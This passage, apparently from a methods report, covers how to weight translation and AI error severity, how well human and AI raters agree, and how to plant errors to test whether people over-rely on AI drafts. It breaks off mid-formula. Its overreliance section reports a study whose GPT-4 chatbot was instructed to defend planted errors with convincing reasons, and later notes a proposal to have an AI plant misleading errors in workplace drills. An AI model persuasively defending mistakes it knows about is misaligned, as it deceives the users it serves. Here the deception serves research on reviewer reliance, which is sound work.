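Other papers describe MQM's recommendations differently. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives 10 as the suggested weight for a critical error, while *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) gives it as the recommended weight for a major error. Anyone who reports an "MQM score" therefore needs to include the weights.

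*Experts, Errors, and Context* tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5, now the usual value, because it best balanced stable scores with the ability to tell translation systems apart. The weight is therefore not an estimate of harm. The 2024 paper also compared weights by stability, checking whether repeated random samples produced similar rankings. The average correlation was 0.27 for weights of 1, 5 and 10, and about 0.05 for each of three other sets, including 1, 5 and 25. Even the best set was not very stable, and a set could give stable rankings without reflecting how much harm the errors do.

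Because no set of weights is clearly right, researchers should test whether their conclusions hold under several. The European Parliament's translation service uses multipliers of 50, 150 and 1,500, equivalent to 1, 3 and 30, according to the Directorate-General for Translation's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024). The table applies three sets of weights to the two final briefs and to a third with five major errors.

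| Weights (minor, major, critical) | Five minor errors | Four minor, one critical | Five major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 25 | 5 | 29 | 25 |
| 1, 5, 10 | 5 | 14 | 25 |
| 1, 3, 30 | 5 | 34 | 15 |

The brief with only minor errors is best under every set of weights. Whether one critical error is worse than five major ones depends on the weights. If a minor error counts as 1 and a major one as 5, the brief with the critical error scores worse only when a critical error counts as more than 21. Reporting that threshold lets readers who see the stakes differently draw their own conclusions.

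If an AI model does the rating, researchers should calculate the total penalty themselves. In *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026), AI judges listed errors and also gave each page a score out of 100. The judges were told to penalise major errors more than minor ones, but not by how much. The paper therefore treats those scores as separate from MQM and uses fixed weights to calculate a penalty from the listed errors.

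### Why length can hide a grave error

Translation metrics usually divide the penalty by the length of the text. The formula in *LQM* is:

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{total severity weight}}{\text{number of words}}\right)\right)$$

If the brief has 600 words, the version with five minor errors scores 99.2 and the version with the wrong budget scores 95.2. Both scores look excellent, but a pass mark separates the versions better. In an example from Lommel and colleagues, a text passes if it has no more than 10 penalty points per 1,000 words. The first version has 8.3 and passes, while the second has 48.3 and fails. But if the second version grew to 3,000 words without any new errors, it would have 9.7 and would pass with the same wrong budget.

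Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, argue that tolerance for errors grows more slowly than length. They asked quality managers at three large buyers of translations how many minor errors they would accept in texts of different lengths. One client would accept five errors in five pages but only eight in twenty. The proposed limit follows a logarithmic curve:

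$$E(x) = a \ln(1 + bx)$$

Here $x$ is the number of words, and $a$ and $b$ come from a client's own tolerances. The curve in the worked example allows 5 points in 1,000 words. Doubling it to match the limit of 10 would allow about 17 points in 3,000 words, so the longer brief would fail.

This is evidence of what three clients find acceptable, not of how much harm errors do. Gladkoff and colleagues also focused on minor errors, partly because more serious ones are too rare for reliable statistics. A logarithmic limit is a reasonable way to judge whether a long report feels careless, but how much a wrong budget matters shouldn't depend on the report's length.

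### Two meanings of severity

MQM's severity levels mainly reflect an error's consequences. Two metrics from 2026 show how much a severity score depends on what its designers ask raters to judge. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored 21 AI models' answers to factual questions from 0 to 4 in half steps. Nguyen and Zang developed semCER for software that reads text from images. It builds on the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct text. semCER weights each error from 0 to 1 by how hard a reader would find it to notice and repair.

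| Position on the scale | *ERRORQUAKE* | semCER |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Correct answer | Cosmetic change, such as a capital letter |
| One quarter | Wrong detail, such as a middle name | Obvious misspelling that the context corrects |
| Halfway | Wrong claim that readers would rely on, such as the year of a major event | Real word that looks odd in its sentence |
| Three quarters | Answer built around a wrong central claim | Visible error that readers can't put right |
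| Top | Largely invented answer, such as a fictitious court case | False text with no sign of an error |

*ERRORQUAKE* gives a wrong middle name 1 out of 4. On the semCER scale, the same mistake would probably get the highest weight if nothing else in the text revealed it. Nguyen and Zang instruct their AI judge to give the top score to a meeting moved from 3pm to 8pm, and tell it that the size of the change doesn't matter.

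The highest scores on the *ERRORQUAKE* scale reflect invention more than harm. An invented novel could score 4, while a wrong dose of a real medicine might score 2.5 or 3. Wang found that 39% of the most severe errors were fabrications but none of the mildest were, and part of that pattern follows from the scale's definitions.

In a pilot study, Wang found that raters could reliably tell only six of the nine levels apart. The human rater used 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 less often than the whole numbers. When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the ranking of AI models by the shape of their error distributions had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original ranking, and with five levels only 0.16. Wang concludes that users must keep all nine levels, but a more cautious reading is that the ranking depends on distinctions that raters find hard to make. Three or four levels with clear examples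 are safer for a study of drafts.

Weighting doesn't always improve a score for a whole text. Nguyen and Zang compared semCER with a simple character error rate that ignores differences in case, spacing and punctuation. The simple rate matched readers' ratings of whole transcriptions as well as semCER or better, with correlations of 0.93 against 0.89 in English, 0.90 against 0.87 in Vietnamese, and 0.76 for both in Chinese. They recommend keeping the simple rate for whole texts.

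Their weights were more useful for deciding which errors to check first. The top tenth of a list sorted by semCER contained 81% to 92% of the damage in the top tenth of the readers' list. But the readers had learned the same scale as the AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that difficulty of repair is the right thing to measure, a question Nguyen and Zang leave open.

### From severity to expected harm

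Consequence and detectability both affect how much harm an error is likely to do, but in different ways:

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{unnoticed}) \times \text{harm if used} + P(\text{noticed}) \times \text{cost of correction}$$

Suppose a budget that is ten times too large would do 25 points of harm if missed, a supplier's fee that is 8% too high would do 5, and correcting either error counts as 1 point of harm. If 95% of readers would notice the budget error, its expected harm is 0.05 × 25 + 0.95 × 1, or 2.2 points. If only 10% would notice the fee error, its expected harm is 0.90 × 5 + 0.10 × 1, or 4.6 points, so it is more dangerous to leave in the brief than the budget error.

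Researchers have to use the probability that readers of the final version will notice an error. If they instead use the chance that an average reviewer notices it, they count the review twice, because an error in the final version has already survived one. Errors that survive a careful review are likely to be harder to notice than the average error in the draft.

A well-hidden error makes a brief more dangerous because the next reader probably won't catch it either, but missing it is weaker evidence of a reviewer's carelessness than missing an absurd budget. A severity score that combined consequence and detectability would therefore penalise reviewers most for the errors they were least likely to find. Researchers should record the two separately and combine them only when estimating harm.

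Security specialists rate software flaws from 0 to 10 on a separate scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the industry group FIRST maintains. In version 4.0, scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10 critical. The base score combines how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw with how much damage could follow, and organisations can adjust it for their own systems.

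CVSS does not measure how hard a flaw is for a programmer to spot. An AI draft that omits a permission check may have a critical flaw even though no line looks wrong. CVSS also does not cover ordinary defects, such as a payroll program that deducts too much tax. The FrontierCode benchmark's division between blockers and non-blockers works as a two-level scale for those defects.

### Agreement between human and AI raters

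Lommel and colleagues report that trained linguists disagree about where an error begins and ends, what type it is and how serious it is. They agree more about large samples than about single sentences, but that is little help when a score depends mostly on one error. The second brief scores 29 if a rater calls the wrong budget critical and 9 if the rater calls it major.

Averaging several ratings makes them more reliable. In *ERRORQUAKE*, three experts rated the same 519 answers. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for a single expert and 0.85 for the average of all three. For AI judges, it was 0.37 for a single model and 0.55 for the average of two. By the standard formula for averaging, it would take about ten such models to match the reliability of the three experts.

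That comparison somewhat overstates the human advantage. The experts rated answers that Wang had chosen to cover the whole range of severity, which tends to raise the correlation, while the figure for the models comes from about 60,000 ordinary answers. Averaging also can't remove a bias that the models share. An expert checked 340 answers that the AI judges had scored 2.0 and found that 34% deserved no more than 0.5. Some of those were correct answers with many caveats, and others differed from the reference only in wording or rounding.

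AI judges might still be useful for finding possible serious errors for a person to check. In a pilot with 100 answers, they flagged every answer that a human rater scored at 2.5 or higher. Only 18% of their flags at that level were correct, which is acceptable for a first search. But the published rates imply that the pilot had only two such answers, so flagging both is weak evidence that AI judges rarely miss a serious error.

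High correlations can also hide systematic differences. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 25 students and four AI models to rate image descriptions in Chinese. Each description had one mistake, in a person's age, gender, clothing colour or clothing type. When raters saw only text, the models' scores correlated with the students' at 0.72 to 0.78.

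The students considered mistakes about gender the worst, followed by colour, age and type of clothing. Three of the four models treated a wrong colour as no worse than a wrong age. Only ByteDance's Doubao reproduced the students' order, though it distinguished less clearly between the types of mistake. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Human rankings also vary, since people in an earlier study rated colour mistakes as the worst.

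Nguyen and Zang found similar correlations between their AI judge and readers who rated single errors: 0.81 in English, 0.66 in Vietnamese and 0.82 in Chinese. A study that uses AI judges should therefore check them against human ratings of its own material, separately for each type of error. Even then, two people should rate every error that might be critical and settle any disagreement, because these few ratings can determine the result.

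### Rare but grave errors

Critical errors are hard to study because they are rare. If one final brief in 100 contains a critical error, a study of 50 briefs has a 61% chance of finding none. Finding none in 50 is also compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. A single critical error adds half a point to the average penalty, as much as an extra minor error in every second brief, so a comparison between two review tools could depend on whether one such error occurs.

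Wang tried to describe rare errors with a formula from the study of earthquakes:

$$\log_{10} N(M \ge m) = a - bm$$

Here $N$ is the number of errors at or above severity $m$. A lower $b$ means that $N$ falls more slowly as severity rises. Wang argues that researchers should report $b$ alongside the error rate, because AI models with the same error rate can differ in $b$. The table shows two such pairs of models, with severity scores from AI judges.

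| Model | Error rate | b | Errors of 3.0 or more per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 0.655 | 4,261 |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 1.122 | 4,260 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59.2% | 1.052 | 3,252 |
| Mistral-Medium-3 | 58.9% | 0.906 | 7,574 |

Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which made serious errors at the same rate despite very different values of $b$. One likely reason is that Wang fitted the formula to different ranges of severity, which started at 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.5 for Ministral-14B in the full set of answers. Qwen3-Next-80B and Mistral-Medium-3 are a better example of models whose error rates don't show how serious their errors are, since one made serious errors more than twice as often as the other. But the counts were small, at about 13 and 30 serious errors in roughly 4,000 answers each. For drafts, the number of errors at each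 severity level is easier to interpret than $b$.

Another problem with a weighted total is that enough small errors can always outweigh a grave one. If a small error has a weight of 1 and a grave one has a weight of 25, a brief with 26 slightly wrong dates scores worse than one with a disastrous budget. Gladkoff and colleagues point out that steeper weights don't change this, because the points still add up. A company that would never accept that ranking can report critical errors separately and use a weighted total only for the rest. Lommel and colleagues note that in many quality systems, a text with a single critical error fails, whatever its total.

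The weakness of a separate critical category is that it depends on the boundary between major and critical errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* omits the critical level because what counts as critical often depends on context, and raters would probably have disagreed. That was sensible for comparing general translation systems, where nobody knew how readers would use the text. In a study of drafts, however, the researchers choose the task, so they can specify in advance which mistakes would make the result unusable.

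For the second brief, a report could then read "one critical error and four minor ones, from a draft with one critical error and nine minor ones". The draft's error counts matter because a final version without critical errors may come from a careful reviewer or from a draft that never had any.

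## Planting errors to test reviewers

Experimenters can test how carefully people review drafts by planting errors in them. They then know where each planted error is, what the correct version says and how serious the mistake would be.

The alternative to planting errors is to label a draft's natural errors, but it is hard to label them accurately. *AtomCite* (2026) describes tests of methods for checking whether a cited page supports a claim. The methods' ranking on planted errors was reversed on 2,468 apparent natural errors, so the researchers audited the natural labels. Of the 608 labels that one method had disputed, about 73% were wrong.

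Natural errors can also be too rare to test anyone on. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) compares planting errors to the requalification of nuclear reactor operators, which uses simulated abnormal events. The main weakness of this method is that people may react differently to planted errors than to real ones, and much of the procedure exists to keep that difference small.

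### Choosing and writing the errors

Experimenters should start by running the AI on tasks like those in the study and having experts classify its mistakes. The mix of error types the experts find depends partly on how they look for errors. In published audits of AI-written clinical notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. *One note in three* (2026), a census of notes from three commercial products, found a far smaller share of omissions, partly because its checking panel confirmed only 6.1% of suspected omissions, against 24.6% of suspected fabrications. A safe approach is to plant equal numbers of each error type and report the results by type, so that readers can reweight them to the mix they think is realistic.

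The most useful natural errors to copy are those that people miss. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI checker to compare drafts that clinicians used with drafts they discarded. The used drafts had fewer errors (0.27 per draft against 0.69), but a few subtle faults, such as failing to escalate a patient's care, were slightly more common in them. That difference of 1.1 percentage points amounts to only one or two of the 132 used drafts, so it is weak evidence about which errors to copy.

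Each planted error should then match a natural one in type and severity, and change as little else as possible. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had an AI plant four kinds of error in chatbot answers. The table applies these four kinds to a sales report.

| Kind of error | Correct sentence | Planted version |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed cause | Late deliveries led customers to cancel | Cancellations led to late deliveries |
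| Missing detail | Sales rose 4%, excluding closed stores | Sales rose 4% |
| Swapped name or number | The northern region grew fastest | The southern region grew fastest |
| Reversed logic | The discount applies to orders over $500 | The discount applies to orders under $500 |

For financial reports, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) adds figures from the wrong period and transposed digits.

Someone has to check that the planted errors are errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked theirs by hand and found that 92.2% of 64 altered answers to technical and other difficult questions were clearly wrong, but only 59.4% of 32 altered pieces of creative writing were. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested AI reviewers on hardware designs. Six of the 120 supposedly faulty designs turned out to be sound, and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half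 of the bugs that the reviewers seemed to miss.

Omissions are especially hard to plant. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, but only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most of the failures, the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Planting only wrong statements, however, can make a test too easy. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and a range of AI reviewers together caught 93. All seven they missed were omissions. People may not share this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

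### Difficulty, placement and controls

The next step is to pretest the errors on people who resemble the participants but won't take part in the main study. Errors that everyone or nobody finds can't be used to distinguish good reviewers from poor ones. The experimenters' own judgment of how hard an error is to find is a poor substitute for a pretest. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems caught 57% to 73% of planted errors graded as subtle, while the weakest caught fewer than 5% even of blatant ones.

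Experimenters should randomise which errors each reviewer sees. A good way is to write a sound and a flawed version of each chosen sentence and pick one at random for each person. If half the reviewers see the correct growth figure of 1.2% and half see 12%, any difference in how often they change the sentence comes from the error, not from the sentence's position or style. Experimenters should also place errors at the beginning, middle and end of drafts, in case reviewers tire. If a planted figure also affects a chart or total, they need to change that too, unless the contradiction is the intended clue.

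Some drafts should have no planted errors, so researchers can see how often reviewers object to sound work. Eleven of the twelve AI models that Mahmud tested missed at most 3.5% of bugs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct designs.

Experimenters also need to check the drafts they believe are free of errors. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Experimenters who overlook a natural error will score a reviewer's correction of it as a false alarm.

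### Hiding the purpose, scoring and debriefing

People who know that a draft contains planted errors will look for them. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) told participants that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its output, but not that some of the output was deliberately false. This was a reasonable compromise, since the warning was true and a sensible employer would give it anyway.

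An ethics committee should approve any concealment, and the consent form can say that the researchers will explain some details only at the end. The errors should also do little harm if a participant remembers them as fact, so a false train time is safer than a false drug dose.

After the session, researchers score the final work unit by unit, keeping planted and natural errors separate. They can then calculate sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) from the counts of hits and false alarms. In the debriefing, they should first ask whether participants suspected anything and when, because the answers are unreliable once participants know that errors were planted. They can then list every planted error with its correction and let people withdraw their data.

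Dong and colleagues used planted errors to test 12 people with teaching experience. The participants rated 12 educational videos on ten criteria, first alone and then while seeing an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They excluded eight of these from the analysis because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video.

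The expert participants rated how far they agreed with each AI score. When a planted score and an accurate one are paired at random, agreement was lower for the planted score about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and perfect detection 100%. The eight exclusions made the test fairer and probably easier, since spotting real AI mistakes sometimes requires outside knowledge. Dong and colleagues separately recorded whether participants moved their own scores towards the planted ones, because someone can doubt an AI's score and still be influenced by it.

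### A chatbot that defends its mistakes

The most detailed experiment with planted errors in everyday writing is by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, to do three tasks with a chatbot built on GPT-4, allowing 15 minutes for each task or trial. A browser extension recorded participants' clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting.

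In the quiz, participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival, once with the chatbot and once without, in scenarios set on the moon and in a desert. The chatbot gave a plausible but wrong ranking. In the summary task, participants summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and the researchers had planted 11 errors in the chatbot's summary, such as a claim that sneezing flushes out "cells" instead of "particulates". For the trip plan, participants gathered information for a visit to Copenhagen, and the chatbot's information contained 20 planted errors, including wrong admission prices and places that aren't in the city.

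For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's work:

$$\text{overreliance score} = \frac{\text{planted errors retained}}{\text{all planted errors}}$$

Someone whose summary kept four of the 11 errors would score 36%. The quiz score measured how much further a participant's ranking was from the experts' ranking with the chatbot than without it, rescaled so that the lowest value in the sample became 0 and the highest became 1. A quiz score of 0 therefore means only that nobody in the sample did better on this measure, not that the participant avoided overreliance.

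After removing incomplete recordings, Liu and colleagues had 62 usable logs for the quiz, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip. They cut the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar sequences of actions, and looked for groups with unusually high or low scores.

| Task | Behaviour linked to high scores | Behaviour linked to low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Copying and pasting 5 or 6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Copying and pasting 1 to 3 times a minute, sometimes editing afterwards |
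| Summary and trip | No distinct pattern | Reading the task page carefully at the start |
| Summary | Scrolling quickly to an obvious place and pasting a long block | Making small edits at precise points |
| Quiz | Going back to the chatbot for each item | Reading the chatbot's answer, then ranking the items alone |
| Quiz | Pausing, then asking the chatbot follow-up questions | No distinct pattern |

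Some of these links follow almost automatically from how the score is calculated. Anyone who pastes a paragraph without editing it keeps its errors, so frequent pasting was bound to go with a high score. The link with careful reading at the start is more informative, because that reading happens before the chatbot has supplied any errors. That link may still not be causal, since more motivated people may both read the task carefully and check the answers.

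The link between follow-up questions and high scores comes from only nine participants and depends heavily on the study's design. Liu and colleagues had told the chatbot to stand by its errors and give convincing reasons for them. One participant said they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me". A score based only on the final answer doesn't show that this person had noticed a possible error. If the chatbot had admitted its mistakes when challenged, the same question might have led to a correction.

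Liu and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that people had doubts but didn't act on them by consulting outside sources. But the quiz rules didn't allow outside information, so participants could question only the chatbot. Their scores therefore combine a failure to notice errors with a failure to resist a persuasive defence of them. Liu and colleagues point out that chatbots do sometimes repeat a mistake when challenged, so the design is realistic in that respect. To separate the two failures, researchers could record the first sign of doubt and randomly vary whether the chatbot defends the error or admits it. The two failures aren't mixed when people review a finished document, because it can't respond to their challenges.

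The score also divides by all 20 planted errors, even though participants in the trip task were likely to see an error only if they asked about the relevant topic. Suppose one person saw five errors and kept four, while another saw all 20 and kept four. Both score 20%, although the first person kept 80% of the errors they saw. A better score would divide by the number of errors each person saw. It would also count the true statements that people discarded.

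### Error rates and suspicion

Planted errors can also change how people use the AI afterwards. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 577 adults in the United States. Participants watched an AI tool make ten attempts to turn a written description into a diagram. Each group saw it fail one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

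They then received new diagrams to reproduce and bid for the right to use the tool, earning $0.50 if it succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Since the bid doesn't set the price, people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth. The table compares the average bids with the expected reward if the tool kept failing at the same rate.

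| Failures seen in ten attempts | Expected reward | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (10%) | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 (30%) | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 (50%) | $0.25 | $0.21 |

People who saw more errors bid less, but their bids fell by only six cents while the expected reward fell by 20 cents. The low bids after a single failure look like underreliance, but participants may have doubted themselves because they had to write their own descriptions for the tool, and some may have disliked gambling. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference (average bids of $0.23 and $0.25).

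The experiment measured how willing people were to use a tool, not how they checked its output, since nobody repaired a diagram. But it does show that the error rate an experimenter chooses can affect reliance later in the session. A reviewer who finds three planted errors in the first draft may read the second differently from a reviewer who finds none.

Experiments often use much higher error rates than people encounter at work. The summary task by Liu and colleagues had 11 errors in a text of less than 700 words. In the census of clinical notes, by contrast, only 31% had a confirmed error of any kind.

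Studies of professionals also often plant errors at high rates. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

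The unrealistic rate of wrong suggestions could have pushed these results in either direction. Seeing so many should have made the radiologists warier than they would be at work, but the ten correct suggestions at the start may have made them less wary. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The same caution applies to *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment in which 20 radiology trainees read written descriptions of cases instead of looking at images. The more advanced trainees showed much less automation bias (the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence).

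Planting errors at a realistic rate makes a study much larger. To give reviewers 200 chances to catch an error, researchers need 400 drafts if half of them contain one, but 4,000 if only one in 20 does. Researchers can compromise by using the higher rate for most participants and a realistic one for a smaller, randomly chosen group. If the two groups catch similar shares of the errors, the larger group's results are easier to apply to ordinary work.

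Participants can grow suspicious during a session even when the overall error rate is modest, because one absurd error may reveal the study's purpose. To check for this, researchers can compare how often people catch the first planted error and later ones. They can also repeat the analysis without participants who said in the debriefing that they had guessed the purpose, though this may remove the most attentive reviewers and should not replace the main result.

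### Estimating the errors nobody found

Software testers use planted errors for another purpose, which is to estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers find a certain share of the planted errors, testers assume that they have also found that share of the natural ones:

$$\text{estimated natural errors} = \frac{\text{natural errors found}}{\text{share of planted errors found}}$$

Suppose reviewers find 8 of 10 planted errors and 12 natural ones in a long report. The estimated total of natural errors is 12 / 0.8, or 15, which means the reviewers missed about three. Experts first need to confirm that the 12 are really errors, since false alarms would inflate the estimate.

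The estimate of remaining errors is accurate only if planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors and find 12 natural ones, the estimate is that they missed three. But if they actually catch only half of natural errors, the report had 24 and they missed 12. The counts would be the same in both cases, so reviewers couldn't tell from them that the estimate was far too low.

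Planting only a few errors adds further uncertainty. If a reviewer catches eight out of ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, which puts the number of natural errors between 12 and 27. Catching 80 out of 100 narrows that range to between 14 and 17. A single report can't realistically contain 100 planted errors, so it is better to combine results from many reports.

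Estimating each type of error separately also helps. Suppose the ten planted errors were six wrong figures and four omissions, and the reviewers found all the wrong figures but only two of the omissions. If the 12 natural errors they found were six wrong figures and six omissions, the estimated totals are six wrong figures and 12 omissions. That makes 18 natural errors, instead of the 15 estimated by pooling both types, and all six unfound ones are omissions.

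### Are planted errors easier to find?

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five AI models as code reviewers. They planted bugs in 100 short pieces of code and took another 50 samples from real bug fixes in well-known software projects. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of bugs it finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and ranges from 0 to 1. The best model scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones.

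That gap can't be attributed to planting alone, because the planted samples were also much shorter, with a median length of five lines compared with 117 for the real ones. Kumar and colleagues consider length the main cause, but their data can't separate its effect from that of planting. All 100 planted samples had 40 lines or fewer, while 48 of the 50 real samples had more than about 50. The answer key for the real samples is also doubtful, because software marked every section that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, and programmers often tidy up other code in the same change.

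Mahmud made a much fairer comparison by using the same 42 hardware designs for both real and planted bugs. The real bugs came from AI-written code, and each planted bug was one small change, such as a swapped operator. Across 12 AI models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). A bug an AI makes while writing code may fit the surrounding code better than one inserted later.

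A gap of this size hardly affects an estimate of the total number of bugs, but it badly distorts an estimate of how many remain. The seeding formula would give about nine unfound real bugs from these counts instead of 28.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar pattern in repairs. When they asked AI models to improve a flawed answer without saying what was wrong, the larger model fixed 86.3% of planted problems but only 70% of problems real users had complained about. The smaller model fixed 42.7% and 26%. This evidence is weaker because the planted and user-reported problems came from different conversations. The AI judge's decisions about whether user-reported problems had been fixed also agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for planted problems).

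All three comparisons involve AI reviewers, so they don't show how large the gap is for people. A study of human reviewers can measure it by including some natural errors that experts have confirmed beforehand. If participants catch 60% of the planted errors and 45% of similar natural ones, researchers can report both rates and use the lower one to estimate how many errors remain after review. Experts will have missed the best-hidden natural errors, so even 45% may overstate the share of natural errors that participants catch.

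### Drills at work

Hunter and colleagues want organisations to plant errors in the AI output that staff use every day. They compare their reliance drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test employees. In their main example, doctors use an AI to draft replies to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small but important medical mistake. A doctor who tries to send it unchanged learns of the mistake immediately.

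A planted error could reach a patient. Hunter and colleagues suggest configuring the email system so that doctors can't send anything during a drill, and letting them suspend drills when a message is urgent. Managers can also time drills to avoid emergencies. If an organisation can't be confident of stopping a drill before it does harm, it should use a separate training environment. Hunter and colleagues put nuclear command and control in this category.

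Blocking the email isn't enough, because a doctor could still repeat the false advice over the phone or copy it into a patient's record. The system should therefore show the correction as soon as the drill ends and keep the original draft ready to replace the altered one, and someone should check the related records. Hunter and colleagues also want investigators to look for harm after every drill, including staff anxiety and excessive distrust of the AI.

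Hunter and colleagues suggest that an AI can plant the errors automatically if instructed to mislead the user. This saves work but is risky in a live system. The hand checks of altered answers show that some planted errors would not be errors, so the organisation might reprimand a doctor for sending a good email. A bank of errors that clinicians have written and checked would be slower to build but much safer.

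A drill also needs a measure of false alarms, which someone can get by checking a sample of the ordinary drafts that doctors reject or rewrite.

A hospital can learn little about any one doctor from drills that plant errors at a realistic rate. A doctor who handles 50 drafts a day would meet one planted error about every 20 working days, or roughly 12 a year. If the doctor caught six of them, the true detection rate could be from about 21% to 79%. Pooling the results of many doctors would tell the hospital more, including whether it needs to change the software or the workload instead of retraining individuals.

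Hunter and colleagues propose a trial to test whether drills reduce overreliance, but they report no results. About 150 medical students would answer multiple-choice questions without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two drills and feedback. A version for drafts would also need to measure repairs and unnecessary changes.

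## Measuring review effort as drafts improve

Someone who has reviewed a hundred AI drafts and found almost nothing wrong will probably check the next one less carefully. This is sensible if errors are rare or easy to fix later, but complacent if the drafts still contain errors that a few more minutes would have caught. Review effort, the time and checking actions a person spends on a draft before using it, is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the effort the draft needed.

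### What to record

Checking a draft is different from doubting it or relying on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies earlier experiments by which of these they measured. One experiment on AI-generated misinformation recorded what people believed and would share, which doesn't show whether they looked anything up. The table lists four ways to record checking.

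| Measure | What to log | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Active time | Time spent on the draft and its sources, without breaks | Careful reading and daydreaming look the same |
| Source lookups | Which source the reviewer opened, and for which claim | Opening a source isn't the same as reading it |
| Tests run | Each test of the code and its result | The tests may not cover the fault |
| Comments | Number and length of comments | A thorough review of a sound draft may produce none |

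Time is the easiest of these measures to collect, but also the one most easily misread. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and often asked them whether they had just been thinking about something else. When their minds had wandered, people were less accurate and took longer to decide that there was no T. Making people slow down may not help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to stop people missing rare targets, and forcing slower responses was one of the six that failed.

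Lookups and tests come closer to checking, but people can also use them as a substitute for it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite evidence that some people take the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and that experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its tests. A log would show that such a developer ran the tests, but not that the tests didn't cover the faulty condition. It can also make a good reviewer look idle, because an expert who already knows the right figure doesn't need to open a source.

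The number of lookups also depends on how visible the errors are. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), some users said they check when a result looks suspicious. These users would check a clumsy draft more than a polished one with the same number of errors, so lookups could fall just because the drafts had become more polished.

Lookups are most useful when the log links each one to a unit of the draft. Researchers can then split the hit rate into two parts, provided that reviewers catch errors only by checking:

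$$\text{hit rate} = \text{share of flawed units checked} \times \text{share caught once checked}$$

In the brief with ten wrong claims, the reviewer changed seven. If the log contains lookups for only those seven, the reviewer missed the other three because they didn't look them up. If it contains lookups for all ten, the reviewer had the evidence for the other three on screen but didn't notice that it conflicted with the brief. More time for checking might help in the first case, but probably not in the second.

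### How much checking is worthwhile

Solomon Shalom Lijo, an independent researcher, works out how long a reviewer should check a draft in *Counting the Bandages*. The model covers someone who has already decided to use the draft instead of starting again. The draft contains one serious error with probability $q$ and is otherwise sound. If the error is there, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is:

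$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average time to find an error. If $\kappa$ is 5 minutes, a reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error within 5 minutes and an 86% chance within 10. Each extra minute is equally likely to uncover an error that is still hidden.

Repairing an error takes $R$ minutes, and an error that nobody finds costs $c$ minutes later. The expected total is the checking time plus the expected cost of repairing or missing an error:

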